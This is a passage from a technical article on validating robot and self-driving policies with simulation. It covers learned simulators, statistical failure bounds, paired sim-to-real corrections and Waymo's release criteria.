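Falls start to become common at the edge of an envelope, so a recording of flawless walking contains no examples of what happens there. A developer could record falls on the physical robot, but simulation is supposed to avoid those tests. Recording falls in a hand-built simulator is safer, but the network then also learns that simulator's errors. The released network also has no input for terrain, so a tester cannot directly set it to simulate a ten-degree ramp.

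In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested another learned simulator on friction and found signs of a related problem. They used a two-dimensional walker whose gait broke down on slippery ground. In the physics simulator, its reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. They gave the learned simulator the first five observations at each friction level and had it predict the rest.

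To compare the motions, they measured how far each new state was from where the body would have been if it had kept its speed:

(1/T) · Σ ‖ x(t + 1) − kin(x(t)) ‖²

Here kin(x) is the constant-speed forecast. In the physics simulator, this measure rose as friction fell. In the learned simulator, it stayed flat across all 13 friction values, and the result held when the policy was retrained on varied friction. A tester who relied on the predicted motion would have seen no sign of the edge.

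Schäfer and colleagues argue that such networks continue a motion without reproducing the forces behind it. But five observations cover less than one stride, so they may not have contained enough evidence of a slippery floor. The measure also includes only the body's height and vertical speed.

### Where learned simulators have ranked policies well

The best evidence for testing in learned simulators comes from robot arms. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after each movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately.

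The team also changed the scenes, which is closer to mapping an envelope. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce success the most, followed by a new background, and that extra objects on the table would reduce it the least. The Pearson correlation between predicted and physical success was 0.86, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. This figure is imprecise because it is based on only a few kinds of change.

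The predicted success rates were too low. The simulator also exposed dangerous behaviour, such as the gripper touching a person's hand while reaching for a block, and the team reproduced it with physical props. But runs lasted only eight seconds, and contact with small objects was still hard to simulate.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.983, for six policies that each attempted the same 90 physical sessions. Its simulator was trained on failures as well as successes. But it was given the actions each policy had taken in the physical session, so the policy never had to react to the simulator's own images, and accumulated errors had less chance to affect the result.

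Other simulators of robot arms show why training data should include failures. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the simulator generated a clean lift, apparently because it was trained mostly on successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that such false successes were most common for weak policies. Its improved simulator cut the average error in success rates, relative to a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But making a simulator more pessimistic is not enough. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), labelling every altered action as a failure reduced false optimism but also made good actions look bad.

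For cars, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) compares results for six versions of a driving policy in a learned simulator with tests of real vehicles. It reports that the rankings matched, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for braking too late. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts good results and the other bad ones. With six versions, the 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.98 to −0.09. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of road trials. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes another driving simulator, mentions favourable impressions from road testers but gives no road-test figures.

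These results don't contradict the audit, because DeepMind and Xiaomi compared policies within one simulator, while Singh compared simulators by the policies they produced. Ranking policies is also easier than estimating a small failure probability. *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator, and the two sets of success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to choose between a policy that succeeds 29% of the time and one that succeeds 85%. But if the tolerance is a 1% failure rate, an error of that size could make a policy that fails in almost 4% of runs look safe.

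## Combining many simulated runs with few physical ones

A simulator that is wrong by a few percentage points can still reduce the number of physical tests needed, provided the developer can measure the error and correct for it. Measuring the error also takes physical tests, which are scarce. Research on robot arms often has the budget for only 10 to 60 physical trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). Several statistical methods try to get more information from such small samples by combining them with hundreds or thousands of simulated runs.

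### Bounds from simulation alone

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) derives bounds on a robot's performance from simulated rollouts alone. It treats the whole simulator as a random number generator. Each rollout starts from random conditions and produces one number, such as 1 for a fall and 0 for no fall. The robot's joints, foot contacts and neural network size all affect how often each number comes up, but the bounds hold for any distribution. The tester therefore needs no equations for the robot, and a complicated robot needs no more rollouts than a simple one.

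If *k* of *n* independent rollouts fail, the upper bound on the simulated failure probability is the largest value that is still compatible with so few failures:

U = max { q : P(at most k failures in n runs, if the failure probability is q) ≥ b }

The bound is correct with probability at least 1 − b. With no failures, it reduces to the zero-failure rule. With two failures in 299 rollouts, it is about 2.1% at 95% confidence.

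The same method works for continuous measurements such as energy use or tracking error. To find a level that 95% of runs stay below, the tester sorts the recorded values and takes one near the top. With 59 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all runs stay below the highest recorded value. Bounding the average also requires a known upper limit on the measurement, because an enormous value that occurs once in a million runs could raise the average without appearing in the sample.

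These guarantees depend on the simulator reproducing the real distribution of outcomes exactly, which Vincent and colleagues accept it never quite does. A small mismatch can make the bound unreliable. Suppose a robot falls in 0.5% of simulated runs and 2% of physical ones. A tester who runs 299 simulations will get a 95% upper bound of 2% or more only if at least two of them end in a fall. The chance of that is 44%, so the "95%" bound is right about the physical robot's fall rate less than half the time.

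### Adding the gap to the bound

The simplest correction adds the size of the sim-to-real gap. The total-variation distance, *d*, is the largest difference between the simulated and the real probability of any event:

d = max over all events A of | P_real(A) − P_sim(A) |

Failure is one of these events, so its two probabilities cannot differ by more than *d*. It follows that

p_real ≤ p_sim + d

Vincent and colleagues use a related measure, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which counts only shifts towards higher costs. For a pass/fail outcome, it gives the same inequality.

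Suppose a policy completes 30,000 simulated rollouts without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure rate in simulation, p_sim, is below about 0.0001. If its real failure rate, p_real, exceeds p_sim by at most *d* = 0.02, the bound on p_real is about 0.0201. A million rollouts without a failure would lower the bound to 0.020003, and no number of further rollouts could bring it below 0.02.

The developer still has to find *d*. Vincent and colleagues suggest using past experience or comparing simulated and physical runs, but concede that choosing a value may be difficult. For a single condition with a pass/fail outcome, the comparison is circular. If the simulated failure rate is close to zero, showing that *d* is at most 0.02 requires showing that the physical failure rate is at most about 2%. That takes 149 failure-free physical trials, which would support the 2% figure without any simulation.

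The inequality reduces the number of physical tests needed only when a developer measures the gap in some conditions and applies it to others. A developer who has found a gap of less than two percentage points on ten floor surfaces might reasonably assume the same for another kind of tile, but not for a gym mat.

### Choosing the best of many policies

A bound computed for one policy isn't valid if that policy was chosen from several because it had the lowest bound. Vincent and colleagues imagine 100 identical policies, each with its own simulated runs and its own bound. The bounds differ only by luck, so a developer who picks the policy with the lowest bound is picking the luckiest set of runs.

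If each bound is correct with probability 1 − b, the lowest of *m* bounds may be correct with a probability of only (1 − b)^m. For 100 policies at 95% confidence, that is 0.6%. To restore the intended confidence, the tester calculates each bound with a smaller error rate:

b′ = 1 − (1 − b)^(1/m)

The correction adds little work in simulation. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 runs without a failure for one policy and 754 for each of 100 candidates. If every policy faces the same random scenarios, the results are no longer independent and the tester has to use b/m instead, which raises the number to 757. The developer could also choose the winner by any method and then test only that policy on 299 new runs. This is better for physical tests, where 754 trials per candidate would be infeasible.

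Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated robot hand turning over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They compared 20 plans, with 30 simulated runs each, and chose the plan with the lowest bound. The bounds were supposed to be correct at least 80% of the time. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bounds were correct less often than that, while the corrected ones met the target. All the experiments were in simulation, including those on the sim-to-real gap, which used a simulator with a changed setting in place of the real world.

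Retraining and rechecking a controller after each failed check weakens the confidence figure, just as the restarts did in the 2022 walking tests. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained controllers for a pole balanced on a cart and for a quadrotor drone. Whenever a controller passed a simulated check, they enlarged the set of starting states and trained it further. To pass, a controller needed a failure probability of at most 1% at 99% confidence, which takes 459 clean runs under the zero-failure rule. The drone's final set of starting states was 224 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically. But they retrained and rechecked the controller after each failed check. With 20 attempts, the upper limit on the chance of accepting an unsafe controller rises from 1% to about 18%.

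The guarantee also has no term for the gap between simulation and reality. It covers simulated starting states and disturbances, while the physical tests covered three starting positions for the cart and one course for the drone, flown with and without a large fan blowing. The final controllers did well in these tests. An early cart controller had passed a simulated check over a smaller region but could not keep the pole balanced in what was apparently a physical test. Two early drone controllers also passed their simulated checks but then failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region predicts better transfer to hardware. The failures could also mean that the simulated checks gave false confidence, although the drone course may have gone outside the small region that the first check covered.

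### Correcting the average with paired tests

A developer can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it, which can work better than adding a worst-case gap. Measuring the error requires paired tests, which run the policy in the same scenario once in simulation and once physically.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs, and the developer repeats 50 of the scenarios on hardware. The robot succeeds in 46 of these 50 in simulation (92%) but in only 41 on hardware (82%). The simulator overestimated the success rate by ten percentage points, and subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 80%.

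In general, let F be the physical result of a scenario and G its simulated result. With *n* pairs and *k* additional simulated runs, the estimate is

estimate = β · (average of G over the k simulated runs) + (average of F − β·G over the n pairs)

In the example, the weight β is 1. Any fixed β gives the right answer on average, because whatever the first term adds, the second removes. The choice of β affects only the variance, which is

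(1/n) · [ Var(F) − 2β·Cov(F, G) + β²·Var(G) ] + (1/k) · β²·Var(G)

With a very large *k*, the last term disappears. The rest is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and substituting this value leaves

(1 − r²) · Var(F) / n

where *r* is the correlation between the paired results. Physical tests alone would have a variance of Var(F)/n, so *n* pairs are as informative as n/(1 − r²) physical tests. Statisticians call G a control variate, meaning a cheap measurement that moves with an expensive one.

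Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction, usually with β fixed at 1. Statisticians developed it to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, for example in classifying galaxies. Fixing β at 1 can increase the variance of the estimate. If F and G have equal variance, the estimate's variance is 2(1 − *r*)·Var(F)/n, which is lower than with physical tests alone only when *r* is above 0.5.

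| Correlation between paired results | What 50 pairs are worth with the best weight | With the weight fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 50 physical tests | 27 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.72 | 104 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 250 |

The correlation measures how well the simulator captures the differences between scenarios. If a simulator overestimates every score by 20 points, its correlation is still 1, and the paired runs remove its error completely. A simulator with the correct average can have a correlation of zero if it predicts failures in the wrong scenarios, in which case it does not reduce the number of physical runs needed.

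### Savings in driving and on a quadruped

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to tests of a real car at NVIDIA. Their simulator rebuilt recorded scenes from the car's sensor data, so they could pair each physical drive with a simulated one under the same driving policy. They estimated the car's average nearest distance to another vehicle at intersections, using 138 pairs and 781 additional simulated scenes. The correlation between the physical and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 83%. They calculated that physical driving alone would have needed 807 scenes to reach the same precision, almost six times the 138 they used. Even with a perfect simulator, this figure could not have exceeded 919, the total number of scenes.

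This is a large saving, but for a quantity that is easy to estimate. The nearest distance in a rebuilt scene depends heavily on the road layout and the other cars' positions, both of which come from the recording. Its average, about ten metres, doesn't show how often the car came within half a metre of something.

The same study provides the clearest test on a legged robot. The researchers gave a quadruped 200 random speed commands, measured its tracking error for two seconds each time, and repeated the commands in simulation. They added 400 runs in simulation only. The correlation between simulated and physical errors was 0.07, so the simulated runs did not reduce the number of physical tests needed.

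Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the physical error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, which could then not be used to correct the model. The other 150 pairs were as informative as about 212 physical tests, 6% more than the 200 actually run. Luo and colleagues report that matching their result would have taken 38% more physical tests, but that figure appears to leave out the 50 training pairs.

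The car and the quadruped differed mainly in what varied between scenarios. The recording supplied most of the relevant differences to the car's simulation, but the quadruped's simulator had to predict from its own contact and motor models which commands the robot would follow badly.

### Savings in robot manipulation

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picked up objects and put them down. They call the method SureSim. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

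The first policy had learned to move only a toy tomato, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. The study used 60 paired evaluations and up to 700 additional simulated objects. Each paired evaluation averaged five physical attempts from different starting positions, for a total of 300 attempts. The correlation between the simulated and physical results was 0.72. Adding the simulated results narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have required about 80 physical evaluations, so the saving was just over 25%.

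With the best weight and 700 simulations, the variance formula predicts about 115. SureSim saved less, partly because it fixes the weight at 1 and partly because its intervals are more conservative. Its intervals remain valid for any sample size, whereas control-variate intervals usually depend on a variance estimated from the same small sample. Badithela and colleagues tested this by using a second simulator in place of reality, so that they could calculate the true average. The control-variate intervals contained that average less often than they should have, and adding simulations could make the problem worse. SureSim's own guarantee requires the additional simulated objects to come from the same population as the physical ones, but the researchers took them from a separate library that they had filtered for similar items.

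A second policy, π0, was a general-purpose model that the researchers had fine-tuned on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated runs showed that this position was harder than the others, but they could not predict which objects would cause trouble in the easy positions.

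### Doing without pairs

Pairing requires recreating a physical scenario in simulation, which is difficult when nobody has measured exactly where a block lay or which foot was on the ground. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simulated twin with a neural network that predicts the physical result from a description of the scenario. The network can train on any related data, including data from simulations, other regions and older versions of the policy. The formula for the estimate is otherwise the same.

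In one driving test, the network learned from results in the United States and was used to help estimate a policy's average error in Germany, which reduced the variance of the estimate by 15% to 20%. In another, using results from five older policy versions reduced the variance for a sixth by 38%, so 200 tests gave an estimate as precise as about 325 would have given without those results. The first test compared planned paths with recorded ones, and the second used a closed-loop simulation in place of road tests, so neither measured a real car driven by the policy. The researchers also used 5,000 simulated attempts at stacking blocks to improve an estimate from 100 physical attempts by a different policy. The gain was modest but consistent.

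The paired estimate can be unreliable if the developer stops testing as soon as the results look good. Chen and Weng avoid this with a betting-based method, which they tried on the Unitree G1 and Go2 robots. It builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which used simulators to choose the bets but produced a single estimate without a confidence interval.

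For every possible value μ of the robot's true average, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against μ. After a physical trial with the result *y*, the gambler's money M becomes

M_new = M_old · [ 1 + λ·(y − μ) ]

where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If μ is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method therefore rules out each μ whose gambler reaches 20 dollars, and the values that remain form a 95% confidence interval. The tester can look at the interval after every trial and stop at any point.

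The simulators influence only λ. Before each trial, the method combines their predictions, giving more weight to the simulators that have predicted earlier trials well. Bad simulators lead to bad bets, which make the interval wider but not invalid. Across all their tests, Chen and Weng's intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from nine other methods, 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer, and only 10% narrower with ten or fewer. For the Go2, they used artificial probability distributions instead of simulator results. These distributions contained no information about the robot, so the gain in those tests must come from a better betting strategy.

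### When the physical tests contain no failures

All these methods estimate averages, and they save fewer physical runs when the average is a small failure probability. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of physical runs but only 0.01% of simulated ones. There is a 36% chance that fifty physical runs will all succeed. In that case, the paired simulated runs will almost certainly all succeed too, so the difference within each pair will be zero. With a weight of 1, the correction and its estimated variance will also be zero. The developer will get an estimate of about 0.01% with a tiny error bar, although the true failure rate is 200 times higher.

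Using a valid confidence interval avoids this mistake, but the simulated estimate still doesn't tighten the bound when every physical trial is clean. In the betting method, the largest allowed bet that failures are rarer than μ multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − μ) after each clean trial. Starting with $1, the gambler has (1 − μ)^(−n) dollars after *n* clean trials, which reaches $20 exactly when (1 − μ)^n falls to 5%, as in the zero-failure rule. A tester with a perfect simulator would make the largest bet and get the same bound as someone with no simulator.

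No method can avoid this limit without assuming something about the simulator. A misleading simulator can produce the same results whatever the real failure probability *p* is. If a method reports an upper bound below *p* whenever *n* physical trials pass without a failure, it will be wrong with a probability of at least (1 − p)^n. Fifty physical tests without a failure therefore can't rule out a failure probability of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence, whether the developer has run a thousand simulations or a billion.

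A developer can reach a smaller number only by assuming that the simulator is accurate to within some *d*. Years of comparisons on similar machines, for example, may justify this assumption, but the safety claim then depends on it, and the developer should state it.

A simulator that reproduces only a few of the physical failures does little to reduce the number of physical tests needed. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of physical runs and 0.1% of simulated ones, and every scenario that fails in simulation also fails physically. Even in this favourable case, the correlation between simulated and physical outcomes is only about 0.31, because the simulator misses nine failures out of ten. The variance of the estimated failure rate falls by about 10%, so 1,000 paired runs give about the same precision as 1,110 physical tests alone.

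Continuous measurements are easier to correct. The smallest gap to another car, or the furthest a robot leans before it recovers, varies in every run, so 50 pairs can show whether the simulator's values are wrong. Luo and colleagues list extreme outcomes as future work in both Sim2Val and X4Val. To turn a corrected distribution of gaps into a crash probability, the developer still needs a model of how near misses turn into crashes, and physical tests without crashes can't check the part of the model where a near miss becomes a crash.

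### Where to put the physical tests

A correction applies only to the mix of conditions in the physical sample. Suppose a warehouse robot falls in 1% of trips on a wet ramp in simulation and 5% in reality, while the simulator is accurate on dry floors. If all 50 physical tests are on dry floors, the measured correction will be about zero, and the corrected estimate for the ramp will still be about 1%. Luo and colleagues explicitly require that the tests in X4Val's final estimate come from the conditions of use, although the network can learn from any data.

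The remedy is to calculate a separate correction for each condition and then combine them by exposure:

estimate = Σ w(c) · [ simulated average in c + measured correction in c ]

The variance of the total is lowest when the number of tests in each condition is proportional to w(c) × s(c), where s(c) is the standard deviation of the difference between paired results. Suppose 90% of trips are on dry floor, where the standard deviation is 0.1, and 10% are on the ramp, where it is 0.45. Of 60 tests, 40 should be on dry floor and 20 on the ramp, instead of the 54 and 6 that would match exposure. This reduces the variance by 38%, which would take 96 tests if they were divided in proportion to exposure. Since s(c) is unknown at first, the developer needs a few pilot tests in every condition. Badithela and colleagues chose their physical tests at random and propose, as a next step, concentrating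 them where the gap is larger.

Mapping an operating envelope calls for a different allocation of physical tests, because the developer has to decide about each condition separately. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and a robot's simulated failure rates on slopes of 5°, 10°, 15° and 20° are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.8% and 12%. Physical tests at 20° would be wasted, since nobody plans to use the robot there. Tests at 15° matter most, because a small error in the simulator would change the decision. If the robot falls repeatedly at 15°, the developer tests it at 10° next.

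This strategy works well if the simulator predicts the right kind of boundary but places it slightly wrong. It can miss a failure well inside the simulated envelope, because passing near the limit doesn't guarantee passing in easier settings, as Digit's physical impact tests showed. Some of the physical tests should therefore use conditions chosen at random from the whole simulated envelope. Twenty-nine such tests without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that the average failure probability across the envelope is below 10%. That is a weak bound, but the tests would probably reveal a simulator that is badly wrong over a large area.

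Disagreement between simulators can also help identify which conditions to test physically. If MuJoCo predicts 1% falls on a surface and Isaac Gym predicts 15%, at least one is wrong, and a few dozen physical trials may show which. Disagreement within a learned simulator can also help identify these conditions, as Singh's audit showed. But agreement doesn't justify skipping physical trials of a condition altogether, because both simulators may share the same fault.

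Several algorithms automate the choice. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2022) compares every combination of condition *c* and simulator *i*, and runs the one with the highest value of

(information expected from running c on simulator i) / (cost of simulator i)

The rule uses a simulator that needs few resources until its results add little, then switches to a more accurate one that needs more. Physical tests could be the most resource-intensive level. *Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (2018) moves toward this by combining pure simulation with augmented-reality tests that include physical parts of the vehicle. Testers should count the time it takes to change the set-up between physical trials, since ten trials on one ramp may take less time than one trial on each of three ramps. *Active Real-World Factor-Based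 Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes earlier work that limits such changes.

Tests that a developer has aimed at the boundary or at disagreements are not a random sample of real use, so averaging them directly would make the policy look worse than it is and distort the correction. Each result needs a weight equal to its condition's share of real use divided by that condition's share of the tests, as in importance sampling. Weighting cannot help with a condition that has no physical tests, so the developer's claim about that condition rests on the simulator alone.

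## How Waymo uses simulation before it opens a service area

Waymo has to combine simulated and physical tests to decide where its taxis can operate safely, and a wrong decision puts passengers and pedestrians at risk. It has published much of its procedure for making these decisions, but few of the numbers.

### Entering a city

Waymo follows the same steps in every city it enters, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). It compares its driving in the city with a proven baseline to find anything unusual there, adjusts the software if necessary, and checks the new version on the road and in simulation. It then removes the human driver, and later admits riders. These last two steps took about three months in San Diego and Tampa. In July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo was starting driverless trips there for its own employees. The first members of the public rode in September,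 and on 14 October Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a car.

The physical tests take place on closed courses, where staff can stage a hazard, and on public roads, where a trained test driver can take over. When the driver takes over, nobody knows whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so Waymo simulates what would have happened if the software had stayed in control. This method is called counterfactual simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes an early use of it.

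Waymo simulates too much driving for people to review by hand. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an AI system called the Critic, which looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo does not publish how often the Critic misses a failure. It also does not publish how many supervised road miles a new city requires, so outsiders cannot calculate how much physical testing the simulations save.

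### The twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. A release is a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a particular service. Waymo applies the criteria before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or changes vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

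| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and misuse | None stated |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses an attacker could exploit | None stated |
| Verification and validation | Whether each function passes the tests set for it | None stated |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to other road users' dangerous actions, compared with a model driver | Central |
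| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Central |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Indirect, through predicted crashes |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Can stand in for road data |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Indirect, through the other criteria |
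| High severity | Coverage of scenarios likely to injure someone badly, and predicted performance in them | Not specified |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug | One source of bug reports |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | One source of expected behaviour |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service | None stated |

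To predict collision risk, Waymo counts both real crashes and those that simulation indicates would have happened if the test driver hadn't taken over. Suppose test drivers take over 200 times in a million miles, and in simulation three of those cases end in a crash. Waymo would add these three to any real crashes. The total depends on how the simulated road users behave. If they brake more readily than real drivers do, the simulation misses some crashes and the predicted rate is too low.

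Favarò and colleagues leave out every target, and even write "X%" for the frequency above which a type of dangerous scenario gets priority. They do so because they think industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. That is a good reason not to impose a common threshold now, but Waymo could still publish its own. Until it does, the tolerance *t* in the definition of an operating envelope is unknown for the largest driverless service in the United States, and nobody outside Waymo can judge how strict the test was.

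Waymo also has no formula for combining the twelve criteria. Favarò and colleagues believe the risks cannot yet be fully summed numerically, so Waymo's managers weigh the results qualitatively. No criterion formally outranks the others, but Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has blocked a deployment.

### Approval with limits attached

Each test method has an owner, who reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax a threshold after seeing the results. A separate team examines the reasoning behind the whole process, but both the team and the board are part of the company. Some states add an outside check. For example, a Waymo filing shows that in November 2025 California's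 Department of Motor Vehicles approved the ODD for the company's driverless service.

The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can leave a difficult condition such as denser fog out of the ODD, install the software on a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. Favarò and colleagues use rain to explain why mileage limits might differ between cities. Two cities can share an ODD that permits rain up to a certain intensity, but the cars will drive through different amounts of rain in each, so the total risk will differ.

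A mileage cap limits the damage from a bad prediction, but it may not reveal the mistake. Suppose Waymo predicts 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles in a new city, and the true rate is ten times as high. With a cap of 500,000 miles, the expected number of such crashes is only 0.1. But there is a 90% chance that none will happen and the prediction will look correct. To notice the error in time, Waymo has to monitor more frequent events, such as minor crashes and near misses.

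### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo published its first large test of this kind in 2021, when its driverless service was confined to the area around Chandler, Arizona. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened there between 2008 and 2017 and replayed each one with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. Many of the crashes involved two vehicles, and the software could replace either driver, so the study ran 91 simulations. The software replaced the driver who had started the conflict in 52 of them and the driver who had to respond in the other 39.

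The software avoided all 52 crashes in the initiator role and 32 of 39 (82%) in the responder role. Waymo (2021) reports that the software avoided or reduced the severity of every crash except those in which another vehicle struck it from behind. The responder result is more informative about driving skill, because any car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal crashes.

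Like a log replay, this method assumes that the other road user would do the same thing again. That assumption is fairly safe for someone who ran a red light without looking. But if the software approaches the junction more slowly than the human driver did, it may arrive after the other car has gone. The replay would count this as an avoided crash, although on another day the slower car might have reached the junction at the same time as the other car.

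The choice of crashes is a bigger limitation. All 72 are crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, so the sample cannot include one that a human would have avoided but the software would cause, for example by misreading an unusual scene. The study's estimate of how many crashes the software would prevent therefore doesn't account for new ones it would cause.

### Tests against an attentive driver

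*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding comparison, in which the software has to avoid a crash or make it less severe when another road user does something surprising. The benchmark is a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", who, unlike any real driver, is never drunk, tired or distracted.

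NIEON takes over when the conflict begins, at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. The comparison therefore isolates the emergency response and does not measure whether the software had been driving carefully or approaching too fast.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues applied the method to the Chandler crashes in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026). They left out cases in which the software was struck from behind or never got into a conflict, which left 16. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. The two-crash difference is weak evidence of better driving, but the software also had the lower injury risk in every simulated event, which matters more.

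These replays also keep the other road user's behaviour the same, whatever the Waymo car does. A real driver who has just pulled out might brake and give the Waymo car more room, or swerve into the gap it was heading for. The result also depends on NIEON's reaction time. Suppose a real attentive driver travelling at 40 mph could stop just short of an obstacle, but NIEON reacts 0.2 seconds later. NIEON travels an extra 3.6 metres before braking and, with firm braking, hits the obstacle at about 16 mph. A small error in the benchmark can therefore give Waymo credit for preventing a crash that a good driver would also have avoided.

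In the release process, Waymo grades its software on each group of scenarios as a whole. A scenario raises the group's score if the software does better than the benchmark model and lowers it if the software does worse, and each group has its own minimum score. The software could therefore pass a group of 100 scenarios after doing better than the benchmark model in 12 and worse in five. Those five may share a feature, such as a cyclist hidden by a parked van, that ought to be outside the operating envelope.

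In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a benchmark called ReD ("Reference Driver"), developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a driver would react, while ReD also models how the driver revises a guess about what others intend and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike NIEON, ReD can slow down before a conflict starts. It needs no human annotation, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. The research behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to yield at an intersection. It is not yet known whether the model is equally realistic in other conflicts.

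### The Waymo World Model

Waymo designed its World Model, introduced in February 2026, to simulate events its fleet has never encountered, whereas crash reconstructions start from recorded events. The World Model is a learned simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, while most driving simulators are trained only on their developer's own road data. Waymo then trained the model further to generate camera images along with lidar readings that match its own sensors.

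Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the Waymo car drives, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it originally yielded. They can change the layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also type an instruction to change the weather or time of day, or to create an entire scene. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a tumbleweed the size of a car. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data, showing how a Waymo car would perceive the same place.

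One demonstration of Waymo's World Model shows a cul-de-sac under standing water. Flooded roads were one of the two conditions for which Waymo withdrew service in 2026, so being able to simulate a hazard does not mean that the driving policy can handle it. Waymo says the World Model creates "a more rigorous safety benchmark", but has not said which of the twelve criteria use its scenes or how much weight those scenes carry.

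### Checking an event that nobody has recorded

Waymo has published no accuracy figures for the World Model. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that internal benchmarks show "the highest level of realism to date", but does not describe those benchmarks. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris". Waymo also tests on roads and closed courses, so her objection is not decisive. The danger of relying on simulated data is greatest for events that Waymo can test only in the World Model.

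The policy should respond to a simulated event as it would to the real one, and a convincing picture alone doesn't ensure that. For example, standing water can reflect a lidar beam away from the car, leaving a hole in the data. If the generated lidar shows a smooth road surface there, the policy receives data it wouldn't get on the real road, even if the camera image looks perfect.

Waymo could check much of this with data it already has. It could keep some rare recorded events out of the training data, have the model generate them from a description and a similar street, and compare how the policy responds to the generated and real versions. It could also test the dashcam conversion by hiding the lidar data from its own drives and comparing the generated lidar with the original. Passing these tests would not prove that the model is realistic for events Waymo hasn't recorded, such as an encounter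 with an elephant, but failing them would be a good reason to distrust those simulations.

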